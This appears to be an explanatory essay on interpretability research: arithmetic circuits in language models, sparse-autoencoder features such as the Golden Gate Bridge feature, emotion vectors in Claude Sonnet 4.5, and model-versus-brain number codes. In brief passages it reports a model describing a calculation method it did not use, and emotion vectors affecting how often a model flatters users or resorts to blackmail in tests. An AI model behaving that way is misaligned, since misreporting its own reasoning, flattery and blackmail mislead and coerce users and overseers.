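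The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points, which takes no multiplication. For 36 and 59 on the period-10 circle, the average is (0, −0.59), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 270 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a full turn, so the last digit is again 5. The network can easily do the equivalent of this doubling with operations similar to taking an absolute value.

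This method has a weakness that the clock lacks. The numbers 36 and 51 are on opposite sides of the period-10 circle, so their average is the centre. So is the average of 37 and 52, although the first sum ends in 7 and the second in 9. More generally, the score for the right answer shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle:

pizza score(c) = |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

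Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. The pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the second network's scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The network got 33 per cent of sums right with only one of its circles left, but 91 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

Small changes in a network's design could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm side by side. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different circuits all share a single, more abstract algorithm. Whether two networks calculate in the same way therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

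### Looking for the clock in language models

To see whether language models use the clock algorithm for ordinary sums, Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds two numbers in stages. The code for each number starts at that number's token. Between layers 9 and 14, a few attention heads (the separate units of the attention mechanism) copy both codes to the last token, the equals sign. The small networks in layers 14 to 18 then build the code for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers.

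Patching supports most of this account. The researchers replaced activations at the equals sign with the values the helix formula predicts for the sum. At some layers, this nine-term formula preserved more of the model's behaviour than the 27 directions in which the activations varied most. Restoring 20 of the 448 attention heads recovered about 84 per cent of what restoring all of them did. The researchers also modelled the inputs to about 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons as combinations of waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. With all other neurons held at their averages, the modelled values gave roughly three-quarters of the accuracy of the real ones.

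The mistakes fit too. Here are the scores of four candidate answers to 36 + 59 if all four circles count equally:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The closest rival to the correct answer, 95, is 85 rather than 94. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was ten too low 46 per cent of the time and ten too high 28 per cent of the time. Failing to carry would also produce answers that are ten too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers ten too low were no more common in such sums, so they think the errors arise in the final step, when the model turns the code into an answer.

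The researchers suspect that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identities, but they could not find the multiplication. They identified only the layers where the code for the sum appears. The pizza algorithm also ends with a point at the angle of the sum, so the patching results don't rule it out. There is therefore good evidence that GPT-J computes a circular code for the answer, but weaker evidence that it uses the clock algorithm to do so. The formula for the sum worked less well in Llama, and the researchers think that model probably uses additional methods.

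A model could in principle add by moving along a straight line, but Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because circles tolerate noise better. They fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's codes for the numbers 0 to 99 (R² = 0.997). Yet adding positions along this line solved fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself solved more than 80 per cent.

### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

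In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, calculates 36 + 59. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features, each of which is active on only a few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. This method does not start from circles or any other formula.

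Researchers found that when the model adds 36 and 59, it calculates the sum's approximate size and its last digit in parallel. In one pathway, features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for a sum near 92. The other pathway doesn't track size but calculates the last digit exactly, combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

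This method doesn't need a separate step for carrying. The schoolbook method adds 6 and 9 to get 15, then adds the 1 to the tens. Here the rough estimate already takes the last digits into account. It only has to be within five of the right answer, because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart.

The last-digit pathway gives the same result as turning a circle with period 10, but its features look like entries in a table. The feature for 6 + 9 responds to that pair of endings and not to others with the same result, such as 7 + 8. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to how people memorise the single-digit addition table.

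When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The features active when it produced the answer were the same as before and showed no sign of this procedure. They explain that the model learned to describe arithmetic from explanations in its training text, whereas its way of doing arithmetic developed as training adjusted its weights. Training doesn't require the two to match, so a model's account of how it reached an answer is poor evidence of how it did so.

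Each table entry covers a narrow case, but the model uses it in many settings. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. It was active in academic references too. The journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995, and a model can work out that year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

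The model can also use an intermediate result in a further calculation. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but other features respond to the multiplication still to come, and the model answers 27.

These results come from a few chosen examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the imitation network reproduces the original imperfectly. They have good evidence that the two pathways contribute to the answer, but it is harder to rule out something resembling carrying in the parts their method missed.

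### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that the models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by following a general algorithm or memorising whole sums.

In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough to preserve most of the model's ability at each of the four basic operations. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For the problem 226 − 68, one of them is active because the result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number or the result leaves a particular remainder after division. No single neuron picks out 158, but more of them raise its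 score than raise the score of any other answer. The researchers could match 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Each problem draws on several rules, so switching off one lowered accuracy without eliminating it. In Pythia, switching off the 25 most relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero.

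The rules also explain some failures. On problems Llama got wrong, the relevant neurons gave the right answer less total support than on problems it got right, sometimes because they failed to respond when they should have. A shortage of rules wasn't the cause, since the problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons.

Pythia's developers saved copies of the model during training, so Nikankin and colleagues could track how the rules developed. The rules already accounted for most of the model's accuracy in the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well, and they accumulated gradually. The researchers found no switch from one mechanism to another like the one in small networks that grok.

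Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so their accounts must be compatible to some extent. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' account, and in Kantamneni and Tegmark's it reads the circle with period 10. Both groups might be describing the same machinery, one from the neurons and the other from the codes that the neurons read and write. The accounts differ over other neurons. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is hard to describe with four waves, and Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the Llama neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found were unlike any they themselves had found in GPT-J.

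### Telling a procedure from a set of rules

Correct answers don't show which method a model uses, because the clock method, the pizza method and a large enough collection of rules can all add two-digit numbers. Problems outside the training data are more informative. The network that learned to add modulo 113 had never seen 70 per cent of the pairs, so it could not have memorised the answers to those. This test is much weaker for a language model, because web text contains so many two-digit sums.

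Longer numbers are a better test of whether a model follows a general procedure. Carrying from column to column works for any number of digits, while a rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't apply to a result in the millions. But a model that gets worse as numbers get longer may still be following a general procedure, because a small chance of error at each step adds up over more steps.

Deleting parts of the mechanism can show more directly whether a model uses one procedure for all sums or separate rules for different kinds. Deleting part of a single procedure should damage every kind of sum, while deleting one of several rules should damage only the sums it covers. GPT-J's helix behaves like part of a shared procedure, since deleting it did about as much damage as deleting the whole activation. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied behave more like separate rules, but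 not entirely, because deleting them also did some harm to problems where the rule did not apply.

A model's errors can reveal just as much about how it calculates. If it uses the pizza algorithm, it should have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. If it fails to carry, it should make errors only on problems that require carrying. If it separates numbers weakly on the longest circle, it should give answers that are wrong by ten.

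A mechanism may also look like a jumble because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use waves of every frequency, which suggested that they had no simple circuit like the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found one by rewriting each number as a power of one fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. Described by these exponents, the network used only a few frequencies, and it multiplied by adding the exponents around a circle. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their own work, since they chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people would recognise.

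A procedure and a set of rules may not be strict alternatives. Each entry in Claude 3.5 Haiku's last-digit table is narrow, but a complete table covers every pair of digits and so is fully general for that part of the task. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), earlier research found that models solving word problems first form an abstract representation of the operation, which stays the same when the wording changes, and then calculate. A model could therefore identify the operation in a general way and carry it out with narrow rules. Beckmann and Queloz likewise expect compact circuits and heuristics to coexist in one model.

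Most of these studies used numbers and answers that fit into single tokens. Fu and colleagues found that a network can learn several different strategies for such sums, while longer sums force it to work with remainders. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that there is still no unified account of how language models do arithmetic. Even a complete account would describe a mechanism that handles only finitely many numbers, and philosophers dispute whether any such mechanism can determine which rule a thinker is following.

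### Multiplication errors in 2026

Recent work on errors suggests that one account of addition will not extend to other operations. Earlier in 2026, Wen and colleagues had proposed that models adding ten-digit numbers estimate each carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down. In 36 + 59, the last digits add up to 15, so the estimated carry into the tens column is 1.5, which rounds down to 1. A little noise would not change that carry. In 36 + 54, the estimate is exactly 1.0, so noise that lowers it to 0.98 would make the carry 0 and the answer 80 instead of 90. As the proposal predicts, errors were common where the estimate was close to a whole number and rare elsewhere.

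Bolton and colleagues tested this idea on multiplication in October 2026, in the study that found wrong tens digits in Qwen3.5-2B usually keep the right parity. For products of two-digit numbers, the carrying model predicted the error rate worse than a flat line would. The researchers suggest that errors interact because multiplication requires adding several partial products, with much larger carries. In 99 × 99, the carry out of the tens column is 17, while in a sum of two numbers it is never more than 1.

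The errors were still far from random. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers differed from the right ones by only 1.1 per cent on average, so they were usually about the right size. In the two highest columns, 64 and 85 per cent of wrong digits were off by one, as a faulty carry would make them. The model seems to track size, parity and exact digits with different reliability, which would fit separate pathways like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B had similar accuracy but made different errors. It got 61 per cent of products right, against 56 for Qwen3.5-2B, yet its wrong tens digits had the right parity only 70 per cent of the time.

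All five models in this study are small, with accuracies between 25 and 61 per cent, and they had to answer immediately in at most ten tokens. The circuits described above also come from small or older models that produce the answer in one step. Frontier models of late 2026 reason at length before they answer and can use software for large calculations. Bolton and colleagues note that AI systems have resolved some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures and produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. We therefore can't infer the mathematical limits of frontier models from arithmetic errors in small ones.

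Writing out the steps also changes the calculation itself. A model that writes down 15, then the carried 1, then the sum of the tens can read each result back as a token before it continues. It then actually follows the schoolbook method in its text, even if each small sum comes from a table or a circle.

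## What researchers call a concept inside a model

Researchers can look for number codes because they know in advance what a code should contain, such as a number's size, its last digit or whether it is odd. They have no such list for bridges, sadness or mistakes in computer programs, so they often search a model's activations for recurring patterns and then work out what each pattern stands for. They call these patterns features or concepts, but use both words in several ways.

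### Three definitions

Researchers most often use "concept" for something people already have and "feature" for the part of a model that matches it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), for example, defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts.

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a hidden variable that shapes a text and has a limited set of values people can interpret, such as past, present and future. Suppose someone writes a gloomy sentence in the past tense about several people. The tone, the tense and the plural all shape the words, but a reader sees only the words. Inferring the values of such variables helps a language model predict the next word.

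*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Fazl Barez, Tung-Yu Wu and colleagues, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge that recurs across contexts. The word "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river depending on the sentence, but the concept of a financial institution stays much the same from one sentence to the next. People need not be able to name or understand the unit, so a model could have a concept of some regularity in text that no one has noticed. Liu and colleagues' definition, by contrast, excludes anything people cannot interpret.

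The survey's definition does not mention a thinker, but it is the closest of the three to the working definition of a concept as whatever lets a thinker treat many cases as cases of one thing. Cognitive scientists usually require more of a concept. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, points out that human concepts stay stable across encounters and individuals and combine systematically into new ones, and concludes that the features researchers recover from language models fall far short of this.

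### Directions and superposition

Most methods for finding features assume the linear representation hypothesis, which states that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. In its strong version, the hypothesis covers all concepts, and an activation h is approximately a sum of directions:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here φ₁ is the direction for one concept and α₁ is how strongly that concept is present. The weak version is only that some concepts are represented this way, and the success of linear probes and steering supports it.

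These directions need not line up with individual neurons. Each layer reads and adds to a running list of numbers, and no operation on that list treats one entry differently from the others, so a concept may be spread over all the entries. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model encodes many more features than its activations have dimensions, so concepts may also have to share entries.

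This is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for many directions that are almost at right angles to one another. An activation with 4,096 entries allows only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, but two directions chosen at random typically have a dot product of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. If one feature is active, a measurement of another is therefore typically off by about 1.6 per cent of the active feature's strength. With 100 equally strong features active, the typical error grows to about 16 per cent, and with 4,000 it is about as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works best when only a few features are active at a time.

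Superposition would explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. However, the survey cites work showing that such neurons can also arise in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own, so finding them does not prove that superposition is the cause.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. In slightly simplified notation, the autoencoder approximates an activation x as follows:

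x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature, which is never negative. The weights wᵢ and the constant cᵢ determine when the feature becomes active, and b is a constant starting point. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many activations:

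|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁(x)|d₁| + f₂(x)|d₂| + f₃(x)|d₃| + …)

The first term measures the error in the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so that most stay at zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Here is a small example with three features in only two dimensions. The activation is x = (3, 4) and b is zero.

| Feature | Direction dᵢ | Weights wᵢ and constant cᵢ | wᵢ · x + cᵢ | Strength fᵢ |
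|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −1), 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | (−2, 1), 0 | −2 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1), −2 | 5 | 5 |

Only C is active, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (3, 4) exactly. Three units of A plus four of B would also give (3, 4), but the penalty would be 7λ instead of 5λ. The penalty therefore makes training favour the description that uses C. The activation alone does not show whether the model treats (3, 4) as one thing or as a combination of two.

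Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use. Few features matched a single neuron. In a random sample from the smallest autoencoder, 82 per cent of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

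### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, whether the text names the bridge or describes it. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activation in every one. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. It resembles the concept cells that respond to both a person's face and their written name, but it is a direction across many entries of an activation rather than a single cell.

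A feature that responded to any bridge or any landmark would pass these tests too, so the researchers also checked how specific this feature was. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 cases in which the feature was active, scoring from 0 to 3 how well the text matched the proposed meaning. The text was consistently about the bridge when the feature was strongly active, but often about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges or tourist attractions when it was weakly active. The researchers had more trouble measuring how reliably the feature responds whenever the bridge comes up, because that requires an unbiased sample of text about the bridge.

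*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on the paper, objects that the Golden Gate Bridge feature's name is misleading, because most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had written in the paper itself that the strongest activations influence the model's behaviour most. They suggested several explanations for the weak ones, including interference from other features, uncertainty about whether the bridge is relevant, and flaws in the autoencoder. Their point about influence justifies the name as a description of what the feature does when it is strongly active, but it would usually be wrong to take an activation of any strength as a sign that the text is about the bridge.

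To test the feature's influence, the researchers fixed it at ten times the highest value they had seen in ordinary use. Claude normally says it has no physical form when asked about it. With the feature amplified, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge and, as Beckmann and Queloz recount, described its orange colour and suspension cables. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, called Golden Gate Claude, which kept bringing conversations back to the bridge.

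The experiment is good evidence that the direction has the meaning the researchers gave it. They had worked out the meaning only from texts that activate the feature, and it correctly predicted what would happen in conversations where the feature is normally inactive. But setting the feature to ten times its normal maximum reveals little about how the model uses it in ordinary text. Deleting features that are active at their usual strength is a better test. Templeton and colleagues did this with a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels". The two features that contributed most to the answer "sad" rather than "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, which the prompt never mentions and the model apparently inferred.

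The dictionary of features was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Concepts that appeared more often in text were more likely to have their own feature. The researchers estimated that finding a feature for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion working features. The model can still have a concept that lacks its own feature. For example, it could identify New York City by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for New York State.

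### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers can also start from a concept and look for its direction. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this for 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "proud" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, then recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories. The vector for "desperate" is the average activation for the "desperate" stories minus the average across all the emotions. They also removed from the vectors the directions along which activations varied strongly in emotionally neutral text.

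This procedure produces a vector for any word, even if the model does not treat the emotion as one thing, so the tests that follow matter more than the vectors. The vectors were most active in other documents where the emotion was present. They also responded to situations that did not name the emotion. For example, the "desperate" vector responded to an eviction notice after 18 months of unemployment. In another test, a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams varied. The activity of the emotion vectors changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous, which would not have happened if they detected only emotional vocabulary.

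The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. They listed 64 activities, had the model choose between the two in every pair, and turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (r = −0.74). Adding the blissful vector while the model processed the text of an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the hostile vector lowered it by 303. Across the 35 vectors tested this way, a vector's correlation with the scores predicted the effect of adding it well (r = 0.85).

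Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that each vector encodes the broad concept of an emotion and that the vectors influence behaviour, including how often the model flatters users or resorts to blackmail in tests. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything. A reader, for instance, can use the concept of grief to follow a novel's plot without grieving. The vectors reflect whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and do not by themselves track any one character's state, including the assistant's.

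### Concepts that form circles

Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. The days do not fit well on a line because Sunday comes both just before Monday and six days after it. The survey counts this 2025 work among the counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis. The finding fits Karkada and colleagues' explanation from word statistics, which predicts a circle for the months.

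If Monday is at the top of a circle and each day is a seventh of a turn further round, then projecting the days onto Monday's direction gives these values:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

Tuesday and Sunday get the same value, as do Thursday and Friday. A line at a slightly different angle would separate the days in each pair, but no line can place every day beside both of its neighbours. The model needs at least two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, as it does for the last digit of a number.

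Defenders of linear methods can reply that a circle lies in a flat plane, so the activation is still a sum of directions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as any subspace of one or more dimensions. This definition keeps the idea that activations are sums, but not the idea that each concept has a single direction.

It also leaves a practical problem for sparse autoencoders. A feature that subtracts 0.7 from the values in the table and sets negative results to zero would be active only on Mondays. Seven such features could describe the whole circle, and each would look like a concept of one day. But someone who examined them one at a time would miss the cycle that connects them, and a model needs that cycle to work out which day comes three days after Saturday. For this reason the survey defines a feature as a geometric structure of any shape that predicts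 a concept's presence and affects behaviour related to it. It also treats the linear hypothesis as an approximation that is useful in some settings.

### No single dictionary

If researchers train an autoencoder twice on the same activations but from different random starting values, they get two dictionaries that often share fewer than half of their features, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The features also depend on the dictionary's size. A single San Francisco feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Features can also interfere with one another. A feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead.

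Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, use a simple example to show that the data may not settle which concepts lie behind them. Suppose researchers observe two patterns of activity, u and v, each half of the time. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | Hidden concepts | What each produces |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | a, three-quarters of the time; b, one-quarter | a produces u two-thirds of the time and v one-third; b always produces v |
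| Explanation 2 | c and d, half of the time each | c always produces u; d always produces v |

In the first explanation, u appears 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of the time, as it does in the second. But someone who observes v would conclude from the first explanation that a and b are equally likely, and from the second that the concept is certainly d. More observations of the same kind would not help distinguish the explanations, because both predict the same frequencies.

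The survey notes that frequent features with clear meanings tend to reappear when a dictionary is retrained, and that broader clusters of related features are more stable than individual ones. It recommends treating a dictionary as one valid approximation among several. Similarly, two maps can divide a country into different regions and both be accurate. But if several dictionaries can be valid, a claim that a model has a particular concept needs evidence beyond the concept's appearance in a dictionary. A convincing description of a feature is not enough either. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatically generated descriptions scored well even when the features came from random structure.

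### Proposals from 2026

One way to choose between dictionaries is to start from a theory of what activations contain. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model's final activation f(x) for a text x is approximately a weighted mixture of the logarithms of probabilities:

f(x) ≈ A × [log p(z₁|x), log p(z₂|x), …] + b

Here p(z₁|x) lists the probabilities of each value of the first concept given the text, A is a table of weights and b is a constant. After "The cats", for example, the subject might be plural with probability 0.99 (logarithm −0.01) and singular with probability 0.01 (logarithm −4.6). The method tries to undo the mixture and recover these logarithms. Unlike in a sparse autoencoder, a value of zero means that something is certainly present, because log 1 = 0, so the penalty must apply to the probabilities and not to their logarithms.

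They built 12 versions of the method, tested them on models from the Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, and report advantages over sparse autoencoders, including on a task spanning 113 datasets. But the theorem makes strong assumptions. It requires that the text leaves almost no doubt about the values of the hidden concepts, which seems unlikely after only a few words. It also assumes that concepts people can interpret generated the text, so it cannot show that the model's own way of dividing up the world matches ours. Many different sets of values could produce the same activation, so the researchers still need to assume that only a few concepts are active at a time.

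Squires and Ravikumar provide a general way to prove whether a given set of assumptions is enough to identify one set of concepts, apart from harmless differences such as the order in which the concepts are listed. Researchers could then choose a method knowing what it guarantees.

Better data can also help separate concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts but not in others. The method can separate sentiment from topic if sentiment changes in some pairs and topic in others, but not if they always change together. In their view, what researchers can learn about a model's concepts depends on what they can do to the model. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

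Shani would rather design concepts into models than search for them afterwards. For example, developers could train a model to predict a meaning that different wordings share, or require its calculations to pass through a layer of explicit concepts. This would make concepts easier to find and edit. But developers would have to decide whose concepts to use, and fixing them too early might stop the model from learning better ones. Shani acknowledges that building a concept into a model does not settle what it means for the model to represent it.

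### Bridges or text about bridges

That last question is easy to overlook because the word "feature" has at least four meanings. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses it for a unit in a sparse autoencoder. Joshi and colleagues use it for any subspace, whether or not anyone can interpret it. The survey uses it only for structures that track a concept and affect behaviour. It can also mean a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge.

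*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends distinguishing the vehicle, the component inside the model, from its content, what the component stands for. A direction that responds to the bridge is a vehicle. Its content might be the bridge itself, or only text and pictures that mention or show the bridge.

Some features track more than wording. Templeton and colleagues found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the names of functions that add numbers in computer programs. It was active on a function named "bar" when the program defined "bar" as addition, but not when it defined "bar" as multiplication. It was also active when "bar" only called another function that did the adding. When the researchers amplified the feature while the model processed a program that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and described the function as returning the sum.

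Here the feature depends on what the program does, and the program is in the text, whereas a bridge is not. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to names, descriptions and photographs of the bridge, and it makes the model more likely to write about it. Beckmann and Queloz regard this as a functional counterpart to having a concept, but they note that a sceptic could reply that any system that predicts text well will contain states that correlate with the things people write about, and that correlating with the bridge does not make a state about the bridge. This leaves the question of what more a feature would have to do, or be connected to, to count as a concept of bridges and not just a detector of bridge-related text.

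## How far the number codes of models and brains agree

Researchers have reported number neurons, mental number lines and concept cells in artificial networks, borrowing all three terms from the study of brains. The shared terms can make models and brains seem more alike than they are. A unit that responds to the token 7 and a neuron that responds to seven dots may have similar tuning curves, although one responds to a symbol and the other to a set. To compare them fairly, researchers have to examine separately the shape of the tuning, how large numbers are compressed, whether the code is the same in different formats, and whether the system uses the code.

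### Peaked and steady tuning

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Yuqi Wu, Shengming Zhao and Jie Chen, August 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering 17 language models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Each model read "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40, while the researchers recorded individual units in the small networks within its layers. The best unit's correlation with the number ranged from 0.68 to 0.98 across the models, measured on numbers not used to select that unit.

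Whether such units looked like number neurons depended on how the researchers selected them. When they ranked units by linear correlation with n, all the top units were monotonic, meaning their activity only rose or only fell. This ranking was bound to favour monotonic units, because a unit with a symmetrical peak in the middle of the range has zero linear correlation with n and comes last. When Wu, Zhao and Chen instead ranked units by how well a quadratic curve fitted them, they found units with peaks in all 17 models. These made up between 0 and 43 per cent of the top 30 units, depending on the model.

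The quadratic method can also miss units tuned to small numbers. A unit with the same tuning as the neuron for four dots described earlier would respond to only a few of the numbers from 1 to 40. A quadratic curve would explain less than 40 per cent of the variation in its activity and would bend upwards instead of downwards, so this method would not count the unit as peaked. Many of the brain's number neurons prefer small numbers, so the study may have missed the units most like them.

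Brains also have both kinds of neuron, those with steady responses and those with peaked ones. The review *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* notes that the two kinds of response could belong to different populations of neurons. The shape of tuning is therefore a weak test of agreement, because a model with either kind of unit, or both, will resemble some part of some brain.

### Compression and repetition

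Models and brains agree best on compression. Tuning curves in the brain are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and several language models space numbers roughly logarithmically. In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the numbers from 1 to 100 as text to the language components of seven vision-language models and found the direction along which the activations varied most. In the four models that were best at counting objects, a logarithmic curve explained about 95 per cent of the variation in the numbers' positions along that direction, and a straight line explained 73 per cent. The other three were much less orderly, and a straight line fitted one of them better.

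The periodic codes in language models have no obvious counterpart among number neurons. Most recordings used too few numbers to reveal a pattern that repeats every ten, but Nieder and Merten tested monkeys with up to 30 dots and found neurons that each responded most to a particular number. This difference is unsurprising, because a monkey looking at dots has no reason to track the last digit of the count.

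### The same number in different formats

If a unit encodes a number and not just a token, it should respond the same way to "17" and "seventeen". Wu, Zhao and Chen selected peaked units using digits, then correlated each unit's tuning curve for digits with its tuning curve for words. The average correlation was between 0.59 and 0.70 in most of the Llama, Phi and Mistral models. Randomly chosen units in these models had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51, so the peaked units are only partly independent of format. The gap between peaked and random units was large in Phi but modest in Ministral.

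| Model | Peaked units among the top 30 | Correlation between digit and word tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 0.69 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 40% | 0.70 |
| Phi-4 14B | 27% | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 0.01 |

The correlations cover all the well-tuned peaked units in a model, including those outside the top 30. In the recordings from people, very few neurons had the same preferred number for dots and numerals. The correlations are not comparable with that result, because "17" and "seventeen" are both symbols, and neither is a set of 17 things.

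In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B arithmetic problems such as 17 + 35 and 91 − 39, either as text or as a picture of the printed problem. For each combination of format and operation, they found 22 directions in the model's activations that control the answer. When they replaced the values along these directions with those from another problem, the model usually gave that problem's answer.

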